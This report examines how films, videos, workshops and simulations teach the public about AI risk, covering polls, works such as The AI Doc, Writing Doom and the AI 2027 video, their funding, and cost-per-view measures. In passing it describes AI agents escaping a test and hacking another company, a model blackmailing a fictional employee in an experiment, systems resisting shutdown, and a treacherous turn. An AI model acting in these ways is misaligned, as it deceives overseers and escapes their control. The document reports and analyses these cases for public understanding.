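# Teaching the public about AI risk through film, workshops and simulations, and the evidence on what it achieves

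## What are people meant to learn about AI risk, and what would count as success?

Public education about AI risk explains to people without technical training how artificial intelligence (AI) may cause harm. Film-makers, charities, universities and campaign groups do this with documentaries, short dramas, online videos, workshops, simulations and games. Their audience includes officials, teachers and students of other subjects, and anyone who comes across a video at home. The risks range from present harms, such as fraud and job loss, to existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

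### The risks

Misuse is the simplest kind of harm to explain. Someone uses an AI system that works well to do damage, such as by cloning a voice for a fraud, faking a video of a politician, breaking into a computer network or getting help with a weapon. Few people need persuading that this could happen. An Ipsos poll for Reuters in August 2025 found that 77% of American adults feared the use of AI to cause political chaos, according to The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows*.

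Employers can replace people with software without any ill will, because it does a task more cheaply. In the same poll, 71% feared that AI could permanently eliminate too many jobs. People worry about more than pay. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes focus groups in which people often spoke of respect and of being replaceable.

The harm to children and relationships comes mainly from chatbots, which some people use as companions. Parents fear that a child will confide in a chatbot instead of a friend, or follow its bad advice. In one much-reported case, the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, led to a lawsuit. Trippenbach and colleagues note that his death coincided with a jump in online searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero until then.

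Loss of control is harder to convey because it rests more on an argument than on cases. The argument runs roughly as follows, though critics dispute each step. Companies are building systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Training rewards behaviour that scores well, but the companies cannot reliably tell from the result what a system will aim at in new circumstances. Almost any aim is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running and has access to money and computers, so a system may come to resist correction whatever its aim is. If it is also more capable than the people supervising it, they may not notice in time or may be unable to stop it.

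In July 2026, AI agents (systems that act on a computer without step-by-step instructions) belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. At first neither company knew, which makes the incident something like an example of loss of control. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports this along with a warning from Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. But Trippenbach and colleagues cite surveys in which both experts and the general public consider catastrophic outcomes unlikely. A film about loss of control therefore has no agreed estimate of the risk to teach.

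The kinds of harm can also be hard to tell apart. A break-in at a bank by an AI is misuse if a criminal ordered it and loss of control if nobody did. A viewer who misses that difference may conclude that better policing would deal with both.

### Five aims

A film or workshop on these subjects can try to change five things: knowledge, attitude, salience, intention and action. Knowledge is what a person can correctly state or explain, and questions with right answers can test it. Attitude is how worried, favourable or supportive they say they are, which has no right answer. Salience is how high they rank an issue among the problems they think important. Intention is what they say they will do, and action is what they then do. Researchers also often ask for a risk estimate, the percentage chance a person gives to an outcome such as extinction caused by AI. Although this estimate is a number,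 it doesn't measure knowledge, because nobody can mark it right or wrong.

Dreksler, Law and colleagues' 2025 review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, treats thinking, feeling and acting as separate parts of how people respond to the world, none of which translates directly into the next. The review also found that the vast majority of survey questions about AI cover only what people think.

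A hypothetical school secretary watches an hour-long documentary about losing control of AI. Afterwards she can explain the argument step by step, better than most of the audience, but she thinks it is wrong. She believes machines will do as they are told, and she puts the chance of extinction close to zero. She still worries far more about rents and hospital queues than about AI. On the exit form, she ticks "no" beside "Do you plan to contact a politician?" A month later she finds her son talking to a chatbot at two in the morning, remembers a remark in the film about how little the law requires of AI companies, and writes to her representative to ask for an age limit.

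The film did well with her on knowledge and action, but the form recorded no effect on attitude, salience or intention. The man in the next seat could easily leave badly frightened and sure that he will sign a petition, yet be unable to explain why a system might resist being switched off and never take any action.

Which of the two results is better depends on what the maker wanted. A viewer who understands an argument and rejects it can satisfy a teacher but not a campaigner, or at least not on the same grounds. The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit organisation, says in *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) that it works to "create urgency and encourage action". That is a legitimate aim, but a rise in worry counts as an educational success only if people were too calm beforehand, and whether they are too calm about extinction is disputed.

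Asking viewers whether they feel better informed is of little use for measuring any of the five. In *Public understanding of AI & media influence*, a video for Washington State University, Kirkpatrick reports that people who engage with news and online discussion of AI feel they know more without necessarily knowing more.

### The formats

In three of the formats, the audience only watches. A documentary presents real people and events, usually through interviews, and runs from half an hour to feature length. A short fiction film uses actors to tell an invented story in which the risk happens to a character. An online explainer is a video of a few minutes to an hour in which a presenter or an animation makes an argument to viewers who can stop watching at any moment.

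In two other formats, viewers respond during the film. An interactive film pauses for viewers to answer a question or make a choice, which determines what they see next. In a participatory film workshop, a host pauses the film between segments so that the group can vote on questions and discuss the answers. The discussion differs each time, even when the film is the same.

In a role-play simulation, participants play governments, companies or other actors, make decisions and see the results, often over several rounds and with a facilitator who decides the consequences. A game also has rules and decisions, but players can win or lose, and they can usually play without a facilitator, alone or with friends.

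The formats differ in cost per person and in the data they give an evaluator, which are view counts for a video and votes for a workshop. Workshop participants vote in a room where the host and their neighbours may be watching.

### Where the public starts

Most people have heard of AI, but not a great deal. HispanicAd's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports on a spring 2025 survey of adults in 25 countries by the polling organisation Pew Research Center. The median share who had heard or read a lot about AI was 34%, while 47% had heard a little and 14% nothing. Kirkpatrick cites earlier Pew work in which only 30% of Americans could recognise AI in all six everyday technologies on a list that included spam filters and playlist recommendations.

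The Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey is a good guide to how much people care about AI because it measured their concern in two ways. It covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. When respondents weren't steered towards AI, they ranked it below war, climate change, mental health, unemployment and other problems. When asked specifically about AI, 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, and 52% of parents worried that their child might form a friendship with an AI. Only 31% of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

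Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the Foundation, suggest that the gap exists because people see AI as one of many pressures that make life less secure, rather than as a problem in its own right. Someone who fears that software will take their job may well answer "unemployment" when asked what worries them. This explanation seems plausible, though the survey does not prove it. In its press release, the Foundation goes further and says that concern about AI is about to become mainstream. This is a campaigner's forecast, and the Foundation has since tested which messages might help it come true. The low ranking of AI in the survey deserves more trust than the forecast, because a campaigning organisation is unlikely to have hoped for that result.

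The best running record of attitudes comes from the United States, where Pew Research Center asks adults each year whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The shares below, from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), are those who answered "more concerned than excited".

| Year | All adults | Republicans and leaners | Democrats and leaners |
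|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. The total has stayed flat since then, but the parties have swapped order.

### Did the summer of 2026 change the picture?

That series cannot be used to answer the question because its latest round came before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test and before the heads of AI companies began to call for a slowdown. The round ran from 22 to 28 June, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

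Later polls show widespread worry but little sign of a jump. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the question was first asked in March. With 1,277 respondents, chance alone can shift such a figure by almost three points either way. In the same poll, 69% had followed the news about a slowdown and 55% thought slowing down would be a good thing. Soon afterwards, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and about 8 in 10 considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

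Those figures are high, but concern was already high three years earlier. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported a July 2023 survey in which 72% preferred to slow AI down and 86% believed that it could accidentally cause a catastrophe. The sponsor, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, favours caution about AI, and its questions were worded differently from those in the 2026 polls, so the difference in results is not good evidence of a decline. Still, the 2023 results make it hard to claim that the incidents of 2026 created the concern. The clearest recent increase is in worry about work. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers worry that technology will make their job obsolete, seven points more than a year before.

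The importance people give to AI as an issue may have changed more than their attitudes towards it, though it started low. Ahead of the November 2026 congressional elections, 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy, according to Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). AI ranked 11th of the 16 issues. About 4 in 10 voters wanted Congress to give high priority to new laws on AI, compared with 8 in 10 for the cost of living, according to National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues on a longer list described in Gizmodo's *Americans recognize AI as a wealth inequality machine, pollsters find*, but no other issue had gained as much importance over the past year.

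These rankings depend heavily on how the question is asked. *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai*, in the Lithuanian newspaper Kauno diena, reports that when Pew let voters say in their own words what they most wanted candidates to talk about, 29% named the economy and ethics in government came second with 9%, so AI got at most 9%. But when the research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. GZERO Media (2026) published that result on 22 June, again before the incidents. People seem to regard AI as a future problem, so they are more likely to name it when asked about the next five years than when asked about today.

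So AI has become a middling election issue in the United States, and about as many people as before express worry when a pollster raises the subject. None of these pollsters asked the public the same ranking question just before July and again just after it, so it is unknown how much of the change was due to the incidents.

### Why shifts come easily and mean little by themselves

Many people have not made up their minds about AI. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that between 41% and 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave neutral or "don't know" answers about its merits. In the American poll of September 2026, half of respondents were unsure whether AI's effect on society was good or bad, or gave no answer.

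A survey can easily show a shift in an audience like that. Suppose 100 people come to a film screening. Beforehand, 35 think AI is harmful, 23 think it is beneficial and 42 have no view. Afterwards, 14 of the undecided tick "harmful", which raises the share from 35% to 49%. The organiser could truthfully announce a gain of 14 points, although nobody who held an opinion has changed it. Some of the 14 may have been convinced. Others may have picked the answer that seemed to be expected (a demand effect), and would pick differently after a cheerful film about AI in medicine.

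Low salience similarly makes a short-term rise easy to produce. Kirkpatrick explains that communication researchers use the term agenda-setting for the finding that media coverage influences which subjects people think about more readily than it influences their opinions. People who have just spent an hour on any subject will think of it when asked, ten minutes later, to name the most important problems facing the country. AI starts near the middle or bottom of most lists, so it has plenty of room to rise, and only a later survey can show whether the rise lasts a month. Prompted concern has the opposite problem. When 8 in 10 people already want AI under human control, even an excellent film can hardly raise the figure, so a flat result does not mean that viewers learned nothing.

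News events can also distort the results. A survey of an audience in early July 2026 and again in August, with no comparison group, would have measured the combined effect of the film and the OpenAI incident. An average can also hide movement in both directions. In Pew's series, concern rose by ten points among Democrats and fell by ten among Republicans between 2023 and 2026, while the national figure began and ended at 52%. A film that alarmed half of its viewers and irritated the other half could also leave the average unchanged.

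## What films and videos about AI risk have been made, and who pays for them?

### A father-to-be questions the experts

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a feature-length documentary directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, premiered at the Sundance film festival in January 2026 and opened in American cinemas on 27 March. Roher, who was about to have his first child while making the film, asks researchers, critics and the heads of AI companies whether this is a good time to have one. According to Newsday, the team filmed interviews with more than 40 people and assumed that the audience knew nothing about the subject.

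Ted Tremper, one of the producers, outlines the film's story in Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*. The Center is a non-profit whose founders, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, appear in the film. Roher first learns how the technology works, and then how it might go wrong, up to human extinction. His pregnant wife tells him to find some hope. He talks to people who expect great benefits, but he cannot reconcile their account with the earlier one, so he asks the people building the systems about it. The team interviewed three of the five company heads it wanted. Roher is not reassured, and the last act suggests ways for viewers to get involved.

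Another producer, Daniel Kwan, says in the same conversation that nuclear war is an easier subject for a film because it has one obvious worst case, whereas AI could go wrong in so many ways that "you could make a million movies". Focusing on one family gives the audience one story to follow and gives Roher a reason to interrupt experts and ask what a term means. Since any news in the film would soon be out of date, the team concentrated on what drives the companies. In Focus Features' *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc*, the producer Jonathan Wang says the main problem is a race to release the technology as fast as possible.

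Anyone can follow a question about whether to have a child, but it reduces matters as different as job losses, a cure for cancer and human extinction to reasons for or against having one. Viewers cannot easily tell where the experts disagree about facts and where they care about different things. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* describes some whiplash between the people who expected utopia and those who expected the end of humanity. Its reviewer also wanted to hear more from Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher who connects AI development with the politics of Silicon Valley and appears only briefly.

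The film also simplifies an experiment by Anthropic in which a model blackmailed a fictional employee. When Roher asks whether anybody taught it to do that, Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research organisation Palisade Research, answers that it learned to do so on its own. In Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt objects that Anthropic's staff put the model under strong pressure and tried hundreds of prompts before getting this result. Both accounts can be true, since the researchers may have built a situation in which blackmail was an easy option without anybody training the model to do it. But a viewer who hears only Ladish's answer will probably overestimate how readily a model does this in ordinary use. The film reached cinemas four months before OpenAI's agents escaped their test, so Roher could not have used that case instead.

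### Two short fictions

Suzy Shepherd's *Writing Doom* (2024) takes place almost entirely in one room, where television writers have to make an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, the villain of their show's next season. A new colleague who has studied machine learning explains why their plots do not work, and the others raise objections that an audience might have. The film won the grand prize in a contest run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

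Shepherd said on a Future of Life Institute podcast that whenever she was unsure of a point, she gave her doubt to a character. When she had a character ask why people couldn't just turn the machine off, she realized she no longer knew the answer and had to read about it. This method is good for finding the questions a beginner will ask, but less good for showing whether the answers are sound, because the same writer controls both sides of the argument. Shepherd also borrowed lines from talks, a forum comment and the contest's web page.

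One borrowed line compares a superintelligence to the chess program Stockfish. A person playing Stockfish can be sure of losing but can't predict which moves will beat them, since anyone who could predict those moves could play as well as Stockfish. The comparison conveys in a sentence why "how exactly would it beat us?" is a weak objection. But in chess the rules are fixed, every piece is in view, and the players are opponents from the start. The comparison assumes that an AI would also be an opponent, which critics of the loss-of-control argument doubt.

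The film also covers the "treacherous turn", the idea that a system might behave well while it is weak and stop once it is strong enough to get away with it. Shepherd added this only about a week before filming, after a second reader told her that she had missed the main point. Her first reader, a safety researcher, had approved the script without it. The film explains the idea through a small child who inherits a billion-dollar company and has to hire adults to run it, but cannot tell an honest applicant from one who is pretending. This analogy is also incomplete, because it assumes that the applicants already have aims of their own, while researchers dispute whether training gives an AI hidden aims.

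The Future of Life Institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a film of less than eight minutes, in 2017. In it, a chief executive on a stage demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into a dummy's forehead. Fictional news reports then show unknown attackers using swarms of these drones against politicians and later students. At the end, Russell warns viewers that the time to prevent such weapons is running out. Campaigners showed the film at a United Nations meeting on weapons in Geneva.

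The film is about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The sales pitch explains the concept quickly, but the story shows no defence against the drones. Paul Scharre, a specialist in military technology, objected soon after the release that governments would develop countermeasures and that terrorists would struggle to obtain such drones in large numbers. Russell and his colleagues disputed this. The drones in the film do exactly what their owners want, so viewers learn about misuse but nothing about loss of control.

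### Explainers on YouTube

Robert Miles, a British presenter, mostly talks to the camera and works through one problem at a time. His best-known example, filmed for the channel Computerphile, is a tea-making robot with a stop button. If the robot scores 10 points for making a cup of tea and none when someone presses the button, it gains by keeping people away from the button. If its designers also award 10 points for being stopped, the robot may press the button itself, because that is quicker than making tea. Neither way of scoring produces a robot that makes tea and also lets people stop it.

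A viewer can check each step of this argument, which is harder with an interview or a drama. But the argument assumes an idealised machine that pursues only a score. Today's chatbots learn from large amounts of text and from people's ratings of their answers, and nobody writes down their aims as a table of points. Researchers have to run experiments to find out how closely such systems resemble the robot with the tea.

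The animated channel Rational Animations often turns essays into cartoons. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a man asks a wish-granting machine to get his mother out of a burning building, and it blows up the building, throwing her out. The cartoon teaches that an instruction leaves out most of what the speaker cares about. It may also give viewers an outdated picture of the danger, since a current chatbot understands that the man wants his mother alive. It is harder to know whether a system that understands a wish will act on it.

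### A forecast told as a story

The career advice charity 80,000 Hours launched its YouTube channel AI in Context in July 2025 with *We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025). In the video, Aric Floyd presents *AI 2027*, a scenario written by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (80,000 Hours, 2025) summarises the plot. Companies build AI agents, people lose jobs, AI systems speed up the development of better ones, security tightens, and the systems turn out to be misaligned, meaning they do not have the aims their developers intended. People must then choose between slowing down and racing ahead.

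A story has to pick one of the many sequences of events that a forecast covers. Suppose a story has six steps, each with a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The whole sequence then has about a 12% chance (0.7^6). Every added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true as told. Other routes could lead to the same outcome, so the low probability doesn't refute the scenario. But the story form encourages viewers to ask whether these particular events will happen, rather than whether something of this kind could.

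The critic Matt Reardon complained that the video told a story without making an argument. Other critics said it badly needed caveats, arguing that the scenario's dates depend heavily on its authors' judgement and that its model of progress produces early dates largely because of the assumptions built into it. 80,000 Hours' description says the video includes some criticisms and counterarguments. It also gives reasons for taking the scenario seriously, such as the lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier predictions and the forecasting record of his co-author Eli Lifland. These are useful reasons to trust the authors, but they don't enable the viewer to check the reasoning.

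The makers chose to tell a story because their channel was new, and they thought a direct case for existential risk would depend more on an audience that already trusted them. One commenter thought the opposite, that a set of specific predictions requires more trust than an abstract argument that states its assumptions. People will watch a story from a stranger, so the makers are right that a story needs less trust to hold attention. But the commenter seems right that it needs more trust to be believed, because a viewer who doubts the narrator has no other reason to accept the predictions.

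The channel's second long video is about a real event from July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The video presents this as a company getting behaviour it had not intended. Reardon thought this video worked better as an argument, while some viewers found it too soft on Musk and others too hard. The incident is fair evidence that developers have imprecise control over what a chatbot writes. It is much weaker evidence about whether a system would resist being switched off, which is a separate step in the loss-of-control argument.

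### The money behind the videos

For about a decade, rich technology donors worried about existential risk focused mostly on elite institutions. They put hundreds of millions of dollars into non-profit organisations and grants, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (April 2026), which describes the turn towards popular video. The most influential of these donors include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype.

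Besides the prize that Shepherd won, the Future of Life Institute has a digital media accelerator, which had funded 30 projects by April 2026. According to its application form, the accelerator plans to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British non-profit, pays established creators for videos because its own channel reaches few people. It sponsored an episode of the science programme SciShow, presented by Hank Green, and worked with another creator on a video called "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

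The Frame Fellowship, in Berkeley, California, trains people who already have an audience. About a dozen creators took part in the eight-week round that ended in spring 2026, including former climate activists and a woman who had made videos about books. They had to devote 60% of their output during the round to AI's effects on society. This could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe, and the rule did not, at least on paper, require them to reach a particular conclusion. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about AI and jobs for an audience that is about 70% women and includes many people in Africa and the African diaspora. She told the newspaper that being in San Francisco made her realise "who is not in the room".

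Donors and the need for clicks both influence what a video contains. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel Species, told the fellows about a video on Anthropic's blackmail experiment that flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video became a hit. Creators who depend on clicks have a reason to choose the most frightening accurate word, and sometimes one that is accurate only about a detail.

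*Ghost in the Machine* premiered at the same Sundance festival as *The AI Doc* but had a very different budget. Its director, Valerie Veatch, paid for it herself, apart from a small grant for archive material, and recorded nearly 40 interviews over Zoom. She connects the history of AI with eugenics and dismisses superintelligence as pseudoscience. In an interview with anlen and Cizek, *Valerie Veatch Connects AI and Eugenics in 'Ghost in the Machine'*, she says that films critical of technology struggle to get funding now that the distributors are technology companies. She adds that meeting the big streaming services' technical standards costs at least $1 million. Hers is only one case, and she has an interest in the explanation, but it suggests that the money available for warnings about extinction is not available for every warning about AI. In March 2026 Engadget reported plans for a cinema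 release of her film that summer and a broadcast on the American public network PBS in the autumn.

A fairly small circle of people appears in the better-funded works. Ladish appears in *The AI Doc* and in a video with Senator Bernie Sanders, and he spoke at the Frame Fellowship's closing event. Kokotajlo is interviewed in both *The AI Doc* and the *AI 2027* video. Connor Leahy, another of Roher's interviewees, belongs to ControlAI, which sponsors other creators. Weiss-Blatt reports that the Future of Life Institute gave Harris's Center for Humane Technology $500,000 for policy work and for "messaging cohesion" among groups concerned with existential risk. Much of the warning in these works comes from people who know and sometimes fund one another, but someone who watches several of them may think that independent sources have confirmed it.

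### Education or advocacy?

The makers of *The AI Doc* describe its purpose differently depending on what they are asked. Kwan has said that the film does not tell people what to do, although it does tell them how to think about AI. Elsewhere he hopes that viewers will leave certain of only one thing, that "the default path we're on is not the one we want". Wang wants them to rally against that path, and Harris hopes for a movement "the size of humanity". Those are campaign aims, even if the film pursues them through a fair amount of teaching.

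What viewers are asked to do after watching supports that reading. Weiss-Blatt describes a closing appeal from Harris and a code that viewers can scan to reach a website. The film is now on the streaming service Peacock, and the Center for Humane Technology uses a page for viewers, *The AI Doc*, to invite them to read a list of policy demands and join a "Human Movement". 80,000 Hours directs its viewers towards careers. People who share its worries criticised this because its job board advertised posts at the AI companies themselves. The charity replied that it lists only jobs it considers good for the world.

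Some filmmakers state their purpose more openly. *Creating Making God* (2025) describes a planned documentary for people who have not yet heard of the risks. Its makers want at least to improve public understanding, and ideally they hope viewers will protest, contact a legislator or join a movement.

The charge of alarmism comes from several sources. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's poor opinion of the technology. Chris Lehane of OpenAI was among the industry figures who blamed inflammatory language for a petrol bomb attack on the home of the company's chief executive. Both men have political or commercial reasons to want less alarm. However, the Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity, and that deserves more weight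 than the industry's complaints. It counts against a video that presents extinction as likely within a few years, but much less against one that explains why some researchers think extinction is possible.

A panel of professors made a different complaint after a screening in May 2026. According to Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices*, they agreed that the film amplifies hype and anxiety, which help AI companies attract investment, contracts and users. The companies' allies, by contrast, think that frightening films harm the industry. Neither side offers figures, and knowing who profits from a claim would not settle whether it is true.

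The dispute over false balance is more useful, because it concerns what the film contains. False balance means treating two views as equals when the evidence strongly favours one. Weiss-Blatt thinks *The AI Doc* does this by giving predictions of extinction the same standing as the views of leading computer scientists. Her best evidence is that the film leaves particular claims unchallenged, such as Ladish's answer about blackmail. She is less convincing when she introduces Eliezer Yudkowsky as a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction, because he has also written about AI risk for more than 20 years and co-founded a research institute on it. Critics on the other side think a third position is missing, that both the hopes and the fears exaggerate what the technology can do. The linguist Emily Bender takes roughly this view and gave interviews for both Sundance documentaries. In *A tale of two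 "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) report that the films could hardly be more different.

Raskin replies that both optimists and pessimists will recognise a strong version of their own view in the film. Tremper did background interviews with more than a hundred people, and he asked each interviewee on camera how a documentary about AI could go wrong. Some warned against a film about killer robots, and others against one that missed how much of the subject was hype. This was a serious effort to represent each camp, but a film can make every camp feel heard without telling the audience how many experts belong to it or how good its evidence is. Equal time may be defensible on a question such as extinction, where experts have no agreed estimate, but it is not enough for a factual claim.

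Leahy claims that selling a sandwich involves more regulation than developing AI. Weiss-Blatt calls this false because laws on consumer protection, discrimination, privacy and much else already apply to AI. But those laws mostly govern what a company does with a product, and Leahy was talking about development. His claim is misleading but not simply untrue, and Roher could have resolved the matter by asking a lawyer.

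Shepherd says that a fiction film with a message feels like propaganda to her, even when she believes the message, because she could make an equally good film in which AI risk did not matter. Green defends his sponsored episode by saying that he wants to expose his audience to a range of views and that he has also interviewed critics of AI hype without sponsorship. He leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". His record makes it unlikely that ControlAI bought his opinion, but a sponsor can also influence an audience by choosing which subjects to pay for.

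### What viewers would need to know

Naming a sponsor only in the description below a video is weak disclosure, because many people never open the description. Fuller disclosure would name the funder in the video itself and state whether the funder chose the subject or saw the script. It would also cover connections that involve no direct payment for the film. Newsday notes that Harris has no financial stake in the success of *The AI Doc*, but Kwan says Harris and Raskin approached the producers before the project existed. Viewers can reasonably want to know this, because Harris's appeal closes the film. The same rule should apply to the other side, including videos paid for by the political groups that Meta, OpenAI and their allies fund to oppose regulation.

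To correct the answer about blackmail, a film-maker would have had to go beyond disclosure and say what the researchers did, what the model then did, and what critics make of the result. Weiss-Blatt also wants audiences to hear what interviewees have proposed elsewhere. Yudkowsky has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and Leahy has called for a 20-year pause in AI development. These proposals show what a viewer who accepts either man's argument may also have to accept, though they don't make either man wrong about the risk. A fair film would let an informed opponent answer a specific claim straight after it is made, and would mark which scenes show real events, which show forecasts and which are invented.

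## How many people do the videos reach, at what cost, and what do view counts show?

Few makers of videos about AI risk publish both what they spent and how long people watched. 80,000 Hours did so for its first two long videos, in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025) by Chana Messinger, who runs the charity's video programme. The last two rows of the table are recalculated from her totals.

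| | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Direct costs | $50,000 | $64,000 |
| Total cost, with staff time | $160,000 | $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched, as stated | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| Cost per hour watched, recalculated | $0.11 | $0.42 |
| Average time per view | 9.4 minutes | 9.3 minutes |

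The stated $0.39 would fit a total cost of about $163,000, so Messinger may have used an earlier figure. The value placed on staff time affects the result more. She counts about 450 hours for each video, assuming the second took as long as the first, and values this time at roughly $110,000 in total. A few months earlier, Floyd had given Abramovitch and Chen (2025) a figure of only $75,200 for staff time on the AI 2027 video, for *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, which lowers the cost per hour to $0.09. On any of these figures, an hour of viewing cost the charity less than $0.50.

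By March 2026 the first video had passed 10 million views and the second 3 million, according to Messinger and Floyd (2026) in *New Video*. If the later views lasted as long as the earlier ones, the cost per hour of viewing has fallen to about $0.10 for the first video and $0.37 for the second.

The makers had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views for their first video. A few hits account for much of the total audience for online video. A video by Drew Spartz's channel Species reached 8 million views in three weeks, according to *Should other EA cause areas try to copy the recent success*. The first round of the Frame Fellowship produced more than 260 pieces. In *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, the organisers estimate that these drew just over 7 million views in total, or about 27,000 per piece.

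Sponsors pay to reach these audiences. Manifund's *AI safety YouTube channel*, a funding page for the presenter Petr Lebedev, lists $120,000 from BlueDot for three videos promoting its courses.

Even so, people online see more complaints about what AI is doing to art and artists than warnings about extinction. *Memes > Doom* describes a collection of roughly 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos about AI from 2026, in which complaints about art made up the largest group of negative videos. Existential risk, data centres and job losses were somewhat less prominent.

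### Views and viewers

Ten million views probably come from fewer than ten million people, because someone who rewatches a video can count more than once. Chen says neither he nor the creators have data on how many different people watched. Adding up views across several channels overstates the audience further if the same enthusiasts follow all of them.

The average view of the 34-minute AI 2027 video lasted a little over nine minutes, but this doesn't show how many views ran to the end. The number could be anywhere from none, if everybody left at that point, to about 2.5 million, if 28% of viewers watched the whole video and the rest left at once. The film-maker Michaël Trazzi, who also posts clips about AI on TikTok, reported that 15.5% of one clip's 1.4 million views ran to the end.

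A video's view count also depends on its thumbnail (the small picture that people click on) and its subject. The team tries dozens of thumbnails for each video and makes most of them after the launch, according to *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails*. A better thumbnail can bring in another million people without making the explanation clearer. Messinger notes that other channels, including the BBC World Service, also did unusually well with videos about the AI 2027 scenario.

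80,000 Hours learned from its advertising that reach can be a poor guide to impact. The charity's review of its work up to mid-2025 reports spending $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media adverts and sponsorship of YouTube creators. Its marketing reached hundreds of millions of people, and its newsletter list doubled between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024. The results generally met or exceeded expectations while the charity judged them mainly by reach, but when it analysed their impact in 2025, it found that promising users cost more to attract than it wanted. It then planned to cut its yearly marketing budget from about $3 million to $1 million. The charity was looking for people who might change careers, which is a narrower aim than public education.

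### A price for a minute of attention

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen wanted a measure that would let donors compare channels. Both are involved in Manifund, a platform that funds such videos. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, and they divide the number of these minutes by the cost:

adjusted minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity of message × alignment of message) ÷ cost

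The first three terms give the minutes people spent watching. Where a creator supplied no data, Abramovitch and Chen assumed that the average view covered 33% of the video. They counted unpaid work as a cost, valued at a normal salary, and subtracted any income from adverts or sponsors.

*Audience quality* is 1 for a person chosen at random from the world, and higher for viewers with more influence or money, or at a turning point in their careers. Abramovitch expects values between 0.1 and 100, mostly between 1 and 10. As an extreme case, he suggests a billion for an audience of only the US president.

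*Fidelity of message* covers how well a video conveys its message and how important that message is. The average Robert Miles video scores 1. If a donor would exchange four minutes of another video for one minute of an average Miles video, the other video scores 0.25. Values normally run from 0.01 to 10.

*Alignment of message* is a score from −1 to 1 that depends on what the evaluator wants viewers to hear. A donor who most wants people to take up careers in AI safety, and values a call to pause AI half as much, would score a video calling for a pause at 0.5. A video with the opposite of the desired message scores −1.

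The AI 2027 video cost $160,000 and got 1.4 million hours (84 million minutes) of watch time, which is 525 minutes per dollar before any adjustment. The MechaHitler video got about 144 minutes per dollar. The table applies four invented sets of weights, all within the ranges above, to the AI 2027 video.

| Evaluator's view of the AI 2027 video | Audience | Fidelity | Alignment | Adjusted minutes per dollar |
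|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary viewers, half listening to a message of some use | 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 53 |
| A fairly good audience and a fairly clear message | 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 788 |
| An excellent audience, and as good as Miles | 12 | 1 | 1 | 6,300 |
| A fairly good audience, but a harmful message | 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −525 |

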